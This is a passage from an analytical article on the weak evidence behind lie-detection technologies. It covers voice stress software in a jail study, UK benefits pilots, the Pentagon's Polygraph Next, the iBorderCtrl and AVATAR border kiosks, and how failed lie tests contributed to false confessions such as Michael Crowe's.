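The gap between 15% and 8.5% is weak evidence that the programs can detect lies, because the average gives every drug the same weight, however few men lied about it. On methamphetamine, the programs flagged 2 of 28 lies and 32 of 286 truthful answers, so a truthful answer was more likely to be flagged than a lie. PCP and opiates raised the average, because the programs flagged 2 of 9 lies about PCP and 1 of 5 about opiates. The five opiate lies are doubtful, since only two men tested positive for opiates and at least three of the five must therefore have reported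 using the drug and then tested negative. The researchers counted such answers as deceptive, although the men may have been wrong about the date.

On average, the programs classified 85% of answers correctly, but most answers were true. For answers about methamphetamine, they were right 81.5% of the time, while treating every answer as true would have been right 91% of the time.

Damphousse and colleagues also tried a more lenient test. A program got credit if it flagged a liar on any of the five questions, even one he had answered truthfully. They left out 34 men who had reported marijuana use but tested negative.

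| Product | Liars flagged | Truthful men flagged | Share of liars among flagged men | Share of liars among all men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA | 14 of 40 (35%) | 38 of 108 (35%) | 27% | 27% |
| LVA | 11 of 40 (28%) | 14 of 95 (15%) | 44% | 30% |

A man whom CVSA flagged was no more likely to be lying than any other man in the jail. LVA did somewhat better, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Its result corresponds to a d′ of about 0.45, less than half of what the Florida team considered the minimum for a useful device. LVA's own trainers did not reproduce this result when they went through the answers one by one, flagging 3 of 68 lies and 45 of 668 truthful answers.

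Two people reading the same output often reached different verdicts. The correlation between the interviewers' verdicts and the company trainers' ran from 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the product and the drug, on a scale where 1 means two readers always agree and 0 means their verdicts are unrelated. The researchers had expected at least 0.80. The CVSA trainer also declined to judge about half of the answers, mainly because the recordings were too loud. The microphone registered nothing unless the interviewer held it directly in front of the man's mouth, and it distorted the chart if it was too close. The room was fairly quiet, and conditions would presumably be worse in an airport or a police station.

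### The LVA distributor's objections

V Worldwide, which distributed LVA, recommended repeating the study. Its chief operating officer, C. David Watson, objected that the interviewers had asked the questions too quickly and that answering in full sentences was unnatural. But the company had insisted on full sentences when the researchers wanted a plain yes or no. Its trainer had also reviewed the plan and replied, "It should work!" before the LVA interviews began.

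Watson's complaint about the stakes is stronger. The researchers had promised the men that nothing they said could be used to harm them, and the men knew that a urine test would follow whatever they answered. A suspect who denies a murder has much more to lose. But many of the men lied anyway, so they evidently had some reason to hide their drug use. Damphousse and colleagues also cite a study with higher stakes, in which Palmatier (2000) used recordings of 100 suspects taking polygraph examinations. Investigators had confirmed that half of the suspects were deceptive and half truthful. CVSA examiners could not tell the two groups apart, though the recordings were not made under CVSA's own procedure.

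### Fewer lies with a computer in the room

During the interviews, the team noticed that the men seemed unusually honest. The same researchers had run an earlier drug survey in the same jail, the Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring programme, without any voice software. They compared the two groups, counting only men who had tested positive:

| Drug found in urine | Denied use in 2003, no voice software | Denied use in 2006, voice software running |
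|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 33% | 11% |
| Cocaine | 52% | 46% |
| Methamphetamine | 62% | 40% |
| PCP | 100% | 56% |
| Any of the drugs (denied all use) | 40% | 14% |

Damphousse and colleagues attribute the drop to the bogus pipeline effect. According to the National Institute of Justice, the arrestees were told that a computer program would detect deceptive answers. According to the full report, however, the interviewers mentioned only a test of stress, though many of the men called it a lie detector anyway.

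The comparison is suggestive, but the men were not randomly assigned to an interview with or without the software, and the two groups were interviewed more than two years apart. The earlier interviews also lasted about 20 minutes instead of five and took place in a hallway instead of a room. Still, 40% of the drug users in the earlier group denied everything, even though both groups knew they would be asked for a urine sample. The alleged lie detector seems to have discouraged denials that the prospect of a drug test had not.

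The effect also varied by drug, as denials of marijuana use fell by two thirds while denials of cocaine use hardly changed. The last row of the table makes the men look more honest than they were, because it counts a man who admitted using marijuana but lied about cocaine as having admitted drug use. In the lenient accuracy test, which counted a lie about any of the drugs, 80 of 283 men lied. The software may mostly have persuaded men to admit their least serious drug use.

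This kind of deterrence does not depend on the software's accuracy, because the men decided what to say before the software scored them. Accuracy matters when an officer uses the score to decide whom to disbelieve, and in the jail the scores were nearly worthless for that purpose. The programs missed 55 of the 80 men who lied despite the computer. The National Institute of Justice adds that the deterrent may fade as more people learn how inaccurate the software is.

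Police officers can easily mistake the software's ability to discourage lying for an ability to detect it. Damphousse and colleagues write that when officers report that voice analysis "works", they generally mean that they told a suspect the computer had caught him lying and he confessed. In the lenient test, an officer who used CVSA this way would have told 38 of 108 truthful men that the computer had caught them lying.

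### Who buys voice analysis

Officers' success stories probably increased sales more than any accuracy test did. In 2006 the manufacturer of CVSA reported more than 1,400 American law enforcement customers, including 162 agencies in California and 161 in Ohio. Training and equipping one examiner cost about $11,500, so Damphousse and colleagues estimated that the agencies had spent more than $16 million in total, even if each had trained only one person. The LVA software alone cost $16,000, and its known users included the Wisconsin prison service.

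The manufacturer's count is 20 years old and was never independent, so it is a poor guide to how many police forces use the device today. It does show that official disapproval had little effect at the time. The Pentagon had barred the military from using CVSA for lack of evidence, yet the manufacturer claimed more than 200 trained examiners in the military and intelligence agencies. Polygraph associations, which had a competing product to protect, persuaded some states, including Kansas, to reserve mechanical lie detection for polygraph examiners, yet the manufacturer listed nine customers in Kansas.

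Businesses have also bought voice analysis. A UK Parliament briefing on deception detection mentions its use in banking and insurance. The idea spread from British insurers to the welfare system.

### Beeps on the benefits line

In 2005 the British government promised to test whether voice software could prevent fraudulent benefit claims over the telephone. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began the tests in May 2007 with the London borough of Harrow. Six more councils joined later that year and another 18 from late 2008. The software, called voice risk analysis, came from Nemesysco, the maker of LVA. The outsourcing company Capita licensed it and trained the staff.

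*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010), a study of four of the councils carried out for the DWP, describes how a call worked. The operator calibrated the software with uncontroversial questions, such as the caller's name and address, then followed a script covering income, savings and other details of the claim. If the software flagged an answer as possibly untrue, the operator saw a message and heard a beep. The operator had to keep to the script and could not challenge the caller. At the end, the operator put the caller on hold and weighed the alerts together with signs such as nervous laughter or stalling. Low-risk claims went ahead with no further checks. High-risk callers faced a second call, a request for documents or a formal interview.

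The New Zealand Herald reported early on that Harrow had exposed 126 benefit cheats in three months and saved £110,000, and that a DWP spokesman wanted the technology used across Britain. Those figures do not show how many honest claimants the software flagged, or how many of the 126 an ordinary telephone review would have found. ITPro's *Is voice risk analysis a sound investment?* reports that the department was spending another £1.5 million on the software although early results varied too much to support a conclusion.

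According to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*, the larger trial covered 45,000 calls and 23 pilots, of which only five counted as successes. Nine councils used the software on new claims, and three of them thought it picked out risky callers without too many false alarms. Of the 12 that used it to review existing claims, one was satisfied. By November 2010 the Department for Work and Pensions had spent £2.16 million and dropped its plans, and a spokeswoman called the software "not very good value for money". A year later, in its *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), officials said they "could not conclude that VRA worked effectively and consistently" with benefit claims.

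The staff whom Adams and colleagues interviewed thought that the telephone call and the script did most to make claimants reveal important information. They considered the beeps unreliable, because background noise set them off and some seemed to come at random. Councils introduced the call and the script along with the software, so they could easily credit the software with results that came from the conversation. This is a simpler explanation for the few successes among many failures, though the software may also work only under certain conditions. A trial could separate the software's effect from that of the call and script by switching off the alerts in a random half of the calls.

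The bogus pipeline effect probably contributed little. Operators read out a message about the technology at the start of each call, but most claimants in the study did not realise the software had analysed their voices. Several said they would have been anxious if they had known.

### Did the software save time?

Benefits staff did value being able to fast-track straightforward claims during the pilots, and they felt that most claimants got a better service as a result. Few claimants noticed any difference. Claimants still had to fill in the paper form and usually send documents, and some found the call an extra burden.

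Staff saved time by skipping checks after a low-risk result, but a council could also save time by skipping the same checks for claims chosen at random. The software improves on random selection only if the people it passes are more honest than the rest. In the jail, 26% of the men whom LVA passed had lied, compared with 30% of all the men in the LVA group. The councils had also used the paper form to remove many difficult cases beforehand. They usually excluded students, self-employed people, people with second homes, elderly claimants, and claimants with learning disabilities or mental health problems. The remaining claims were simpler and may have needed fewer checks anyway.

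The harm to honest people whom the software flagged is harder to judge. Adams and colleagues could not find enough claimants who were rated high-risk but proved to be entitled to the money, or enough who dropped their claim after the call. The claimants whose views they report had all passed. When someone drops a valid claim because a second interview seems too daunting, the council also saves money, and the dropped claim could look like a fraud that the software prevented.

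Some councils kept using the software after the DWP stopped. Left Foot Forward, a British political blog, reported that many were still using it, and The Conversation criticised "a chronic lack of evidence" for it. In the jail, the software added about an hour of work per interview, because staff had to separate each man's answers from the interviewer's questions and interpret the results. The interviews themselves lasted at most half an hour.

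### Polygraph Next

American security vetting relies mainly on the polygraph rather than voice analysis. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that the Defense Department had more than doubled its polygraph testing in a decade, to over 43,000 examinations in one year, most of them to screen staff and applicants. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon has also used the polygraph to look for people who talk to journalists. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages* describes tests of military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff after news reports that the war with Iran had depleted American munitions.

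About 50 Joint Staff officers had taken such tests by early September 2026, according to a New York Times report that Stanciuc cites. A leak hunt has better odds than routine screening for spies because investigators start with a known leak and a short list of possible sources. Even so, if one of the 50 was the source and the test was as accurate as the "suspicious" setting in the National Research Council's example, it would probably catch the leaker but also flag about eight innocent officers.

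Polygraph Next is meant to modernise these tests. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has requested $30.3 million for it, made up of $6.42 million for 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million for each of the following four years. Congress had not approved the request by 25 September 2026. The money would pay for contactless sensors, AI scoring, decision aids for examiners, and cloud storage for data that would help refine the software. The agency wants to use the tools for "insider threat detection" as well as vetting.

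Some of the hardware exists as prototypes, built by two companies that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose in 2023. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research's device tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. Contactless sensors could make an examination less uncomfortable, and perhaps allow one without the person's knowledge. They would not make it more accurate unless their readings are better indicators of lying than those from straps and cuffs.

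No accuracy study of the combined system appears to be public, and the agency did not answer MIT Technology Review's request for details. Its research on eye movements is further along. According to Biometric Update, that research began by testing whether pupils and gaze could reveal deception as reliably as a polygraph, with EyeDetect as the first instrument. Even a clear success would show only that the eye test was as reliable as the polygraph.

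In the 30 September 2026 statement that Sternstein reported, the agency ruled out generative AI, LLMs, "facial action coding", micro-expressions and voice analysis for the current polygraph research. Several of these are among the methods with the weakest evidence, though the agency will "continue to monitor" them for later use. The exclusions don't affect the core of Polygraph Next, because a program can use machine learning to score pulse and skin temperature without any of these methods.

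### What applicants volunteer

An insider told Federal News Network (2026) that the polygraph measures physiology and "not actual truth", that other countries do not use it to catch spies, and that American agencies keep it because they have no other tool. The insider expected AI to produce a better tool.

A more practical defence of the polygraph is that examinations make people talk. When the chart shows a "significant response", the examiner asks for an explanation. Many people then volunteer damaging information about themselves, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An agency can check an admission and act on it even if the reaction that prompted the question meant nothing, so vetting officers could reasonably value the polygraph for this alone.

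But the people who make admissions may not be the ones the agency is worried about. A commentary in Defense One (2025) describes strong applicants who, after an examiner hinted at an anomaly, disclosed minor security lapses, undeclared relationships or casual drug use from decades earlier. These disclosures didn't disqualify them, but did change how trustworthy they seemed. The jail survey similarly produced many more admissions of marijuana use but hardly any more of cocaine use. A spy has far stronger reasons to keep quiet than a man who tests positive for cocaine, and may have practised.

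A fair test of the polygraph as a way to prompt admissions would compare it with an equally long and searching interview without a machine, and include only disclosures that mattered to the decision. It would also include the applicants whom agencies lost for no good reason. According to the same commentary, agencies have halted clearances after an examiner noted elevated reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even though nobody documented any disqualifying conduct. An agency that measures its success by admissions would not notice these applicants, because they had nothing to admit.

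## Pilot projects at borders

A polygraph examination takes at least an hour and a half, so no border agency could give one to every traveller. Several agencies have instead tried automated interviews, in which a face on a screen asks the questions and software analyses how the traveller answers. The best-known European attempt is iBorderCtrl, which ran from September 2016 to August 2019. The EU's research programme, Horizon 2020, paid the whole budget of €4.5 million, according to *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. The 13 partners included Manchester Metropolitan University, several technology companies, the Hungarian police and the Latvian border guard. The trials took place in Hungary, Latvia and Greece.

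### From the webcam to the border post

The partners designed iBorderCtrl for citizens of non-EU countries who enter the EU by land. Before leaving home, the traveller would upload a passport, a visa and details of the trip, then answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. The developers wanted this avatar to adapt its manner to the answers, for example by acting sceptical when the software flagged an answer as a possible lie. The traveller would then receive a QR code.

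At the border, a guard scanned the code with a portable device, checked the traveller's fingerprints, palm veins and face, and saw a risk score. A program called the Risk-Based Assessment Tool calculated the score from the interview result, the document checks and other data. One module could also analyse the Twitter accounts of travellers who consented. Low-risk travellers would get a short check and high-risk travellers a longer one, and the guard would make the final decision.

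The lie detection came from Silent Talker, software that the Manchester researchers had patented. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how it works. Small neural networks find the head and eyes in each video frame, and others decide, for example, whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. The software follows 38 such "channels" and summarises them over one second of video, or 30 frames. Another network then gives each second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for a whole answer is the average:

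*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

Here each *d* is the score for one second in which the face and both eyes were visible. An answer is classified as truthful if *D* is −0.05 or lower, as deceptive if it is 0.05 or higher, and is otherwise left unclassified. Because both cutoffs are close to zero, a small positive or negative *D* is enough to classify an answer.

O'Shea and colleagues say Silent Talker looks for what they call microgestures, such as an eye moving from open to half closed, rather than the micro-expressions critics often say it detects. They let the network find combinations of microgestures that go with lying and do not try to explain them. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, object that micro-expressions last between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second, and that researchers usually film them at 200 frames per second. At 30 frames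 per second, the briefest would take up little more than one frame.

That answers the objection about camera speed, and it means Silent Talker does not depend on Ekman's theory of leaking emotions. It also leaves the developers with no reason to expect a pattern learned from one group of people to hold for another, so only tests on new people can show whether it does.

### Thirty-two volunteers and a suitcase

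O'Shea and colleagues tested the software on 32 volunteers and published the results in July 2018, almost two years after the EU began funding the project. Fifteen volunteers packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered 13 questions truthfully. The other 17 received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. An assistant hid a forbidden item in each person's perfume box, such as soap powder standing in for drugs, a test tube standing in for a biological weapon, or seeds. The "avatar" was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a hidden operator decided when to move to the next question.

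The researchers divided the data in two ways. In the first, seconds of video from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. In the second, they trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one lying. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs.

| People in the test set | Accuracy, truthful group | Accuracy, lying group |
|---|---|---|
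| Also in the training set | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| New to the network | 75.6% | 73.7% |

The figure in the top row is no guide to performance at a border, where nearly every traveller is new to the system. It is probably inflated even for a test of this kind. The 448 video clips produced 86,586 one-second samples, or about 190 per clip. Unless each answer lasted about three minutes, the samples must have overlapped heavily, so the test set contained near-copies of training samples.

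The bottom row is the source of the 75% accuracy that press reports quoted. That average hides wide variation, since the network was right 10% of the time for one liar and 100% of the time for five others. If the nine runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 100% for liars and 57% to 94% for truthful people, so the result for liars is compatible with guessing. The researchers also adjusted the cutoffs by hand using data from the same experiment, which could have raised the measured accuracy.

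The volunteers who acted as liars had to remember a name and birthplace they had only just learned, while the truthful group gave their own. The network may therefore have learned to spot people reciting an unfamiliar biography, which would help against some impostors but not against most people who lie at borders. A traveller who claims to be on holiday but plans to work, for example, would usually give a real name and birthplace and lie only about the purpose of the trip.

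Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik nevertheless took the published rates at face value and asked what a flag would mean if 5% of travellers lied. With the formula for positive predictive value, the answer is

PPV = (0.7366 × 0.05) / (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) ≈ 0.137

If 5% of travellers lied, which is only an assumption, the system would flag 37 of the 50 liars and 232 of the 950 honest people in every 1,000 travellers, so about one flagged traveller in seven would be lying. A flag would be more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about a quarter of all travellers lied. The system would also send the 269 flagged travellers for closer questioning, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of shorter queues unless guards already question more than a quarter of travellers at length.

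### An honest journalist with a score of 48

A journalist was one of the few people outside the project known to have taken the test. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how its reporter answered all 16 questions honestly before crossing the Serbian-Hungarian border. The system classed four of her answers as false and gave her 48 out of 100. A Hungarian police officer said the result suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. The reporter saw her result only after filing a request under European privacy law.

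This false alarm is roughly what the published error rate predicts, though a single case is weak evidence of how often a system fails. If the software wrongly flags 24.45% of truthful answers, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions will have 3.9 flagged on average. The risk category depended on the number of flagged answers, so the system would have had to clear travellers with about four flagged answers to avoid sending typical honest travellers for further checks.

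### What the pilots measured

Accounts of who took part in the trials conflict. Novara Media's *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (2019) reported that for nine months travellers could choose to take the interview at Hungary's border with Serbia, Latvia's with Russia and Greece's with North Macedonia. The European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written answer to the European Parliament, relayed the project's statement that only its own staff had taken part. At least one outsider, a reporter for The Intercept, also took part, although this may have been a demonstration. No public record shows how many ordinary travellers the system interviewed.

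The pilots mainly collected the opinions of border officers. *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's final summary in the EU's CORDIS research database, says that officers from the three countries evaluated the system and its components. It calls the results "very interesting and promising" but gives no error rates. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued for the project's documents with partial success. According to his page *iBorderCtrl*, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not evaluated the share of people the software flagged, its error rate, or whether that rate was higher for some groups. Calculating an error rate requires knowing who lied, but the project could have counted the people flagged in minutes without that information.

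The released documents describe the software platform in fairly full technical detail, but officials blacked out most of the material on its risks. AlgorithmWatch lists headings that remained legible above the redacted text, such as "Ethical implications of false positives" and "proposed risk thresholds". The partners had evidently thought about false alarms, but outsiders cannot find out what they concluded, or how many suspicious answers made a traveller high-risk.

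One document gives the objective as "to one day move beyond research outcomes and onto real products". According to Breyer, a communications plan acknowledged that using the lie detector at borders would require a new legal basis, and proposed approaching members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities to encourage such reforms. Officials had also blacked out parts of this plan, but a technical trick made the text readable.

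### Women, minorities and anxious travellers

In the 2018 experiment, seven of the 10 women were in the lying group, compared with 10 of the 22 men. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the participant's gender was one of the network's 38 inputs. A network trained on these examples could therefore have learned to treat being a woman as a sign of lying.

The nine runs with new people fit this explanation:

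| Participants tested | Number of runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful men | 8 | 80% |
| Truthful women | 1 | 38% |
| Lying men | 4 | 57% |
| Lying women | 5 | 87% |

The network did well on women who lied and badly on the only woman who told the truth, whose result was the lowest in the truthful group. With so few people, this could easily be chance. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance might have affected performance and call for more varied data.

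Ethnicity was unbalanced in the other direction. Four of the 10 participants with an Asian or Arab background lied, compared with 13 of the 22 white Europeans, so a network that learned these proportions would tend to classify the minority as truthful. But the system also had fewer examples of how they look and move. One of its channels measured facial reddening, which a webcam presumably registers less well on dark skin. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, told The Intercept he was concerned that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin.

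Breyer expects such software to penalise disabled and anxious people, according to Biometric Update's *Travelers to EU may be subjected to AI lie detector*. This is plausible for anyone whose face moves differently from those of the 32 volunteers, for example because of a facial palsy or a tic, but it remains untested. The experiment was too small to test for bias. It included three truthful women, whereas a trial needs about 290 truthful people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 20% and 30%.

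### AVATAR, the American kiosk

American researchers had started earlier. The University of Arizona developed AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time) with support from the Department of Homeland Security. The kiosk resembles an airport check-in machine, with a face on the screen that asks questions such as "Are you carrying any weapons with you?" San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) describes sensors that track the eyes, voice, gestures and posture. Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, said the kiosk could detect when travellers curled their toes. That might help expose countermeasures such as pressing the toes to the floor.

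The first border trial was at Nogales, on the Arizona-Mexico border. Volunteers applying for a trusted-traveller scheme, which speeds up crossings for people the authorities have already vetted, spoke to the kiosk. It marked their answers green, yellow or red according to anomalies in the voice, and every applicant then saw an officer. In Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*, Elkins said that the kiosk was designed only to suggest where an officer might probe, not to show that someone was lying. His next university made a much stronger claim in 2018, when it advertised a "lie-detecting kiosk".

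CT Strategies' *‘AVATAR’ Technology Utilizes Artificial Intelligence to Interview Border Crossers*, an article by a consultancy, reports that the kiosk conducted more than 250 interviews at Nogales. The kiosk had trouble with background noise and with people who answered before it finished the question. The EU border agency Frontex later sponsored a five-day test at Bucharest airport in December 2013, according to the University of Arizona (2013). *Lie detector technology tested by customs in Canada* (Norman, 2017) reported that Canada's border agency also helped test the kiosk. The developers tested it in Singapore as well.

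The developers put AVATAR's accuracy at 60% to 75%, compared with 54% to 60% for people, so the kiosk's lowest figure equals the highest human one. Accuracy could be measured on the Nogales volunteers only if someone knew which of them had lied, and people who volunteer for extra vetting probably have less to hide than most travellers. In earlier laboratory work, the AVATAR team assigned participants to be guilty or innocent, so it knew who was lying, but this again raises the problem of acted lies.

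A border kiosk has to be fast enough to keep up with the queue, as well as accurate. AVATAR was too slow, according to Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use*. As of 2018, no agency was using it officially.

### Airport officers trained to spot suspicious behaviour

The United States spent far more on Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme that used people instead of sensors and had cost about $900 million by late 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, began deploying officers in fiscal year 2007 who were trained to watch for behaviour that might indicate a threat.

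That November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in *Aviation Security* (2013) that the available evidence did not show that behavioural indicators could identify dangerous passengers. GAO drew on four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies over 60 years, in which people detected deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better. In the report's title, GAO urged the TSA to limit future funding. It had already criticised the agency in 2010 for deploying SPOT before validating its scientific basis.

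Those studies undermine the idea that border software could simply automate a skill that experienced officers already have. But most of them tested ordinary people as judges in experiments, so they do not prove that trained officers learned nothing at airports. They also leave open whether a computer could judge the same behaviour better.

### Prototypes, volunteers and a human decision

The developers of iBorderCtrl have a reasonable defence against some of this criticism. They were building a research prototype, and early prototypes often perform poorly. O'Shea and colleagues described their networks as untuned and their dataset as possibly too small. Intelligent Automation Network's *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?* adds that iBorderCtrl kept a "human in the loop", so border guards would make any final decision. The Commission said in 2019 that independent experts had assessed the proposal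 and that a technical review had confirmed its scientific assumptions, but it refused to release the evaluation.

More data did not clearly solve the accuracy problem. In a later study, Khan, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, and colleagues trained three types of classifier on 80 interviews, half truthful and half deceitful, and kept the remaining fifth of the data for testing. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that the most useful features were tiny eye movements and that accuracy started at 72%. If the test set held 20 interviews, each error would change the accuracy by five percentage points.

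According to the project's website, problems of discrimination and human dignity "cannot occur" because the test was voluntary. Consent makes a trial more acceptable, but it does not change how often the software misreads a volunteer's face. A traveller who does not see the score also cannot contest it. And some travellers may consent only because they fear that refusing will look suspicious.

Human oversight did protect The Intercept's reporter, since the officer did not pursue the system's suggestion. In the experiments on human oversight, though, people showed little skill in overruling a lie detector, and guards who routinely ignored the score would gain nothing from having it. The partners' plans for products and legal reform weaken the argument that iBorderCtrl was only research. Anyone who intends to sell a lie detector to border agencies needs error rates, and the pilots were the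 obvious place to collect them.

### A successor that its makers do not call a lie detector

A second EU project, TRESSPASS, ran from June 2018 to November 2021 and received €7.9 million from the EU. It aimed to vary the strictness of border checks based on each traveller's estimated risk. According to AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS*, the project built on results from iBorderCtrl and held pilots in the Netherlands, Poland and Greece. One of its 17 components, the Multi-Modal Communication Analysis Tool (MMCAT), recorded facial expressions, head movements and posture during an interview and displayed the readings to the border guard.

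The Dutch research institute TNO developed MMCAT with the company VicarVision. In 2026, after questions from journalists, TNO argued in *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS* that MMCAT detected behaviour, not lies, and that a trained interviewer would interpret the behaviour. Two pilots used the tool, only on consenting test subjects. No real traveller received a risk score, and TNO says nobody developed MMCAT further.

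TNO also defends this kind of tool by arguing that much of the research that finds behaviour useless for detecting lies looks for signs that everyone shares, whereas an interviewer needs to know how one particular person behaves when lying. A personal baseline could capture that, but MMCAT did not have one. Its developers chose the behaviours to record with the help of an experiment based on a card game, looking for those that best indicated lying across players. This makes it hard to maintain that the tool had nothing to do with detecting lies. Two deception researchers, Bruno Verschuere and Bennett Kleinberg, told the Dutch investigative platform Investico that MMCAT was a lie detector or had the same purpose as one, according to Investico's *Verantwoording onderzoek AI aan de Europese buitengrens*.

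The pilots were designed to test whether guards would value such a tool, and the guards responded positively. TNO explains that MMCAT therefore had to look credible to them. Their approval is evidence of demand, not of accuracy. A 2021 business plan, which AlgorithmWatch obtained in redacted form, gave three to four years as the expected time to market. It listed "litigation (i.e. witness interrogation)" as an alternative to border security.

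### Border use as of 2026

No EU border force is known to use iBorderCtrl or MMCAT on travellers. In June 2024 Biometric Update repeated a claim by The Mail on Sunday that the EU might add such software to two new schemes, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. The first registers visitors at the border, and the second will require many of them to get authorisation before travelling. Neither publication cited a confirmed plan. The rumour may come partly from iBorderCtrl's final summary, which claimed that the system already had many of the features planned for both schemes.

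The subject returned to the European Parliament in 2026, when the Dutch MEP Raquel García Hermida-Van Der Walle asked about MMCAT. Bonini (2026) reports the answer from Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration, in *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut*. The article describes no use on travellers, despite its headline. Brunner wrote that funding research "does not imply" deployment, and that the research had improved understanding of the technology's limitations and reliability. He also denied that the Commission had funded projects "specifically developing 'lie detectors'" for border checks. His denial depends heavily on the word "specifically", because the original grant description on CORDIS lists "real-time automated non-invasive lie detection" among iBorderCtrl's technologies.

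## False confessions and the lie detector as a means of pressure

Border officers use a lie detector's score as information. In an interrogation, an officer can also present the score to the suspect as proof that further denial is useless. This can put pressure on the suspect whether or not the score is accurate, and an innocent person has no way to check it.

*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, classifies false confessions partly by what the confessor believes. In a compliant false confession, someone who knows they are innocent gives in to end the interrogation or gain some benefit. In an internalized false confession, the person has come to believe, at least for a time, that they committed the crime. Some people also confess falsely without police pressure, often to protect the real culprit, and lie detectors have little to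 do with those cases.

### How an innocent person comes to confess

Police usually question a suspect alone, so nobody else can contradict them. In an accusatorial interrogation, they may insist for many hours that the suspect is guilty, while suggesting excuses for the crime that imply a light punishment. Eventually the suspect may badly want to sleep, make a phone call or go home. Confessing seems to offer these things immediately, while prison is distant and uncertain. People generally give too much weight to immediate rewards, especially teenagers and people under stress.

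Innocence can make confessing seem less dangerous. The Intercept reports that an innocent suspect who hears that police have found their DNA may assume this is a mistake the courts will correct. It also reports that more than half of the exonerees who had falsely confessed were questioned for over 12 hours.

This explains compliance, but to internalize guilt a person must also stop trusting their own memory. A failed lie test is well suited to causing that because the result supposedly comes from the suspect's own body, which makes it harder to dismiss as a laboratory error than a fingerprint match. If the examiner adds that the machine detects unconscious knowledge, even an honest "I don't remember doing it" no longer counts as a defence.

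Kassin and colleagues describe the case of Peter Reilly, who was 18 in 1973 when he found his mother beaten and bleeding to death. During hours of interrogation, police told him that he had failed a polygraph test and that the test was infallible. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said. Hours later he said it looked as if he had done it, and later still he described slashing her throat with a razor. A jury convicted him, but he was exonerated soon afterwards.

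Such beliefs usually fade, but not always. In Beatrice, Nebraska, four people confessed to a murder after police claimed to have evidence against them and a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed their memories. DNA cleared them 20 years later, but two still had vivid "memories" of the killing.

### The interrogation of Michael Crowe

On the night of 20 January 1998, someone stabbed 12-year-old Stephanie Crowe to death in her bedroom in Escondido, California. Neighbours had called the police that evening about Richard Tuite, a mentally ill transient who was knocking on doors and looking for a girl. Police picked him up the next day, took his clothes and let him go. The federal appeals court ruling *Crowe v. Wrisley* (9th Cir. 2010) quotes at length from the recorded interrogations that followed the killing.

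Detectives suspected the family instead, partly because they saw no sign of a break-in. Stephanie's 14-year-old brother Michael said he had got up at 4:30 a.m. and thought the bedroom doors were closed. The detectives believed her body had been lying in her open doorway by then. They placed Michael and his surviving sister in a children's shelter, away from their parents.

The next day, Escondido police asked neighbouring Oceanside for someone who could operate the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), which performed no better than chance in the Florida experiments. Oceanside sent Detective Christopher McDonough, who told Michael that the government had controlled the device for a long time because it was so accurate. After asking yes-or-no questions, McDonough said the test had shown "some deception" and asked Michael whether he was "blocking out" something in his subconscious.

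A second detective, Ralph Claytor, then claimed that police had found blood in Michael's room and asked him what he had done with the knife. Michael swore that he had not killed her. When Claytor suggested that he had done it but did not remember, Michael began to sob and asked how he could have forgotten such a thing.

Eight years later, Michael told ABC News that he had started to think the machine might be right (*'Innocent Until Proved Guilty?'*, 2006). The police had said that it picked up his subconscious feelings, so he thought he might be lying without knowing it. He was suing the police at the time, but his account fits the recording. The recording can't show how much of his doubt came from the test and how much from the false claim about the blood, because he was told about both in the same interview.

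The final interrogation, on 23 January, lasted more than six hours, while a psychologist watched and advised the detectives. The detectives told Michael that there were two Michaels, a good one and a bad one, and that he would get help if he confessed but go to jail if they had to prove his guilt. He warned them that what he was about to say was "a complete lie", then said that he had stabbed his sister three times. He said he was lying only because they had given him those two paths. Yet by the end he said, "I think I did it." The interview produced both a compliant confession and signs of an internalized one.

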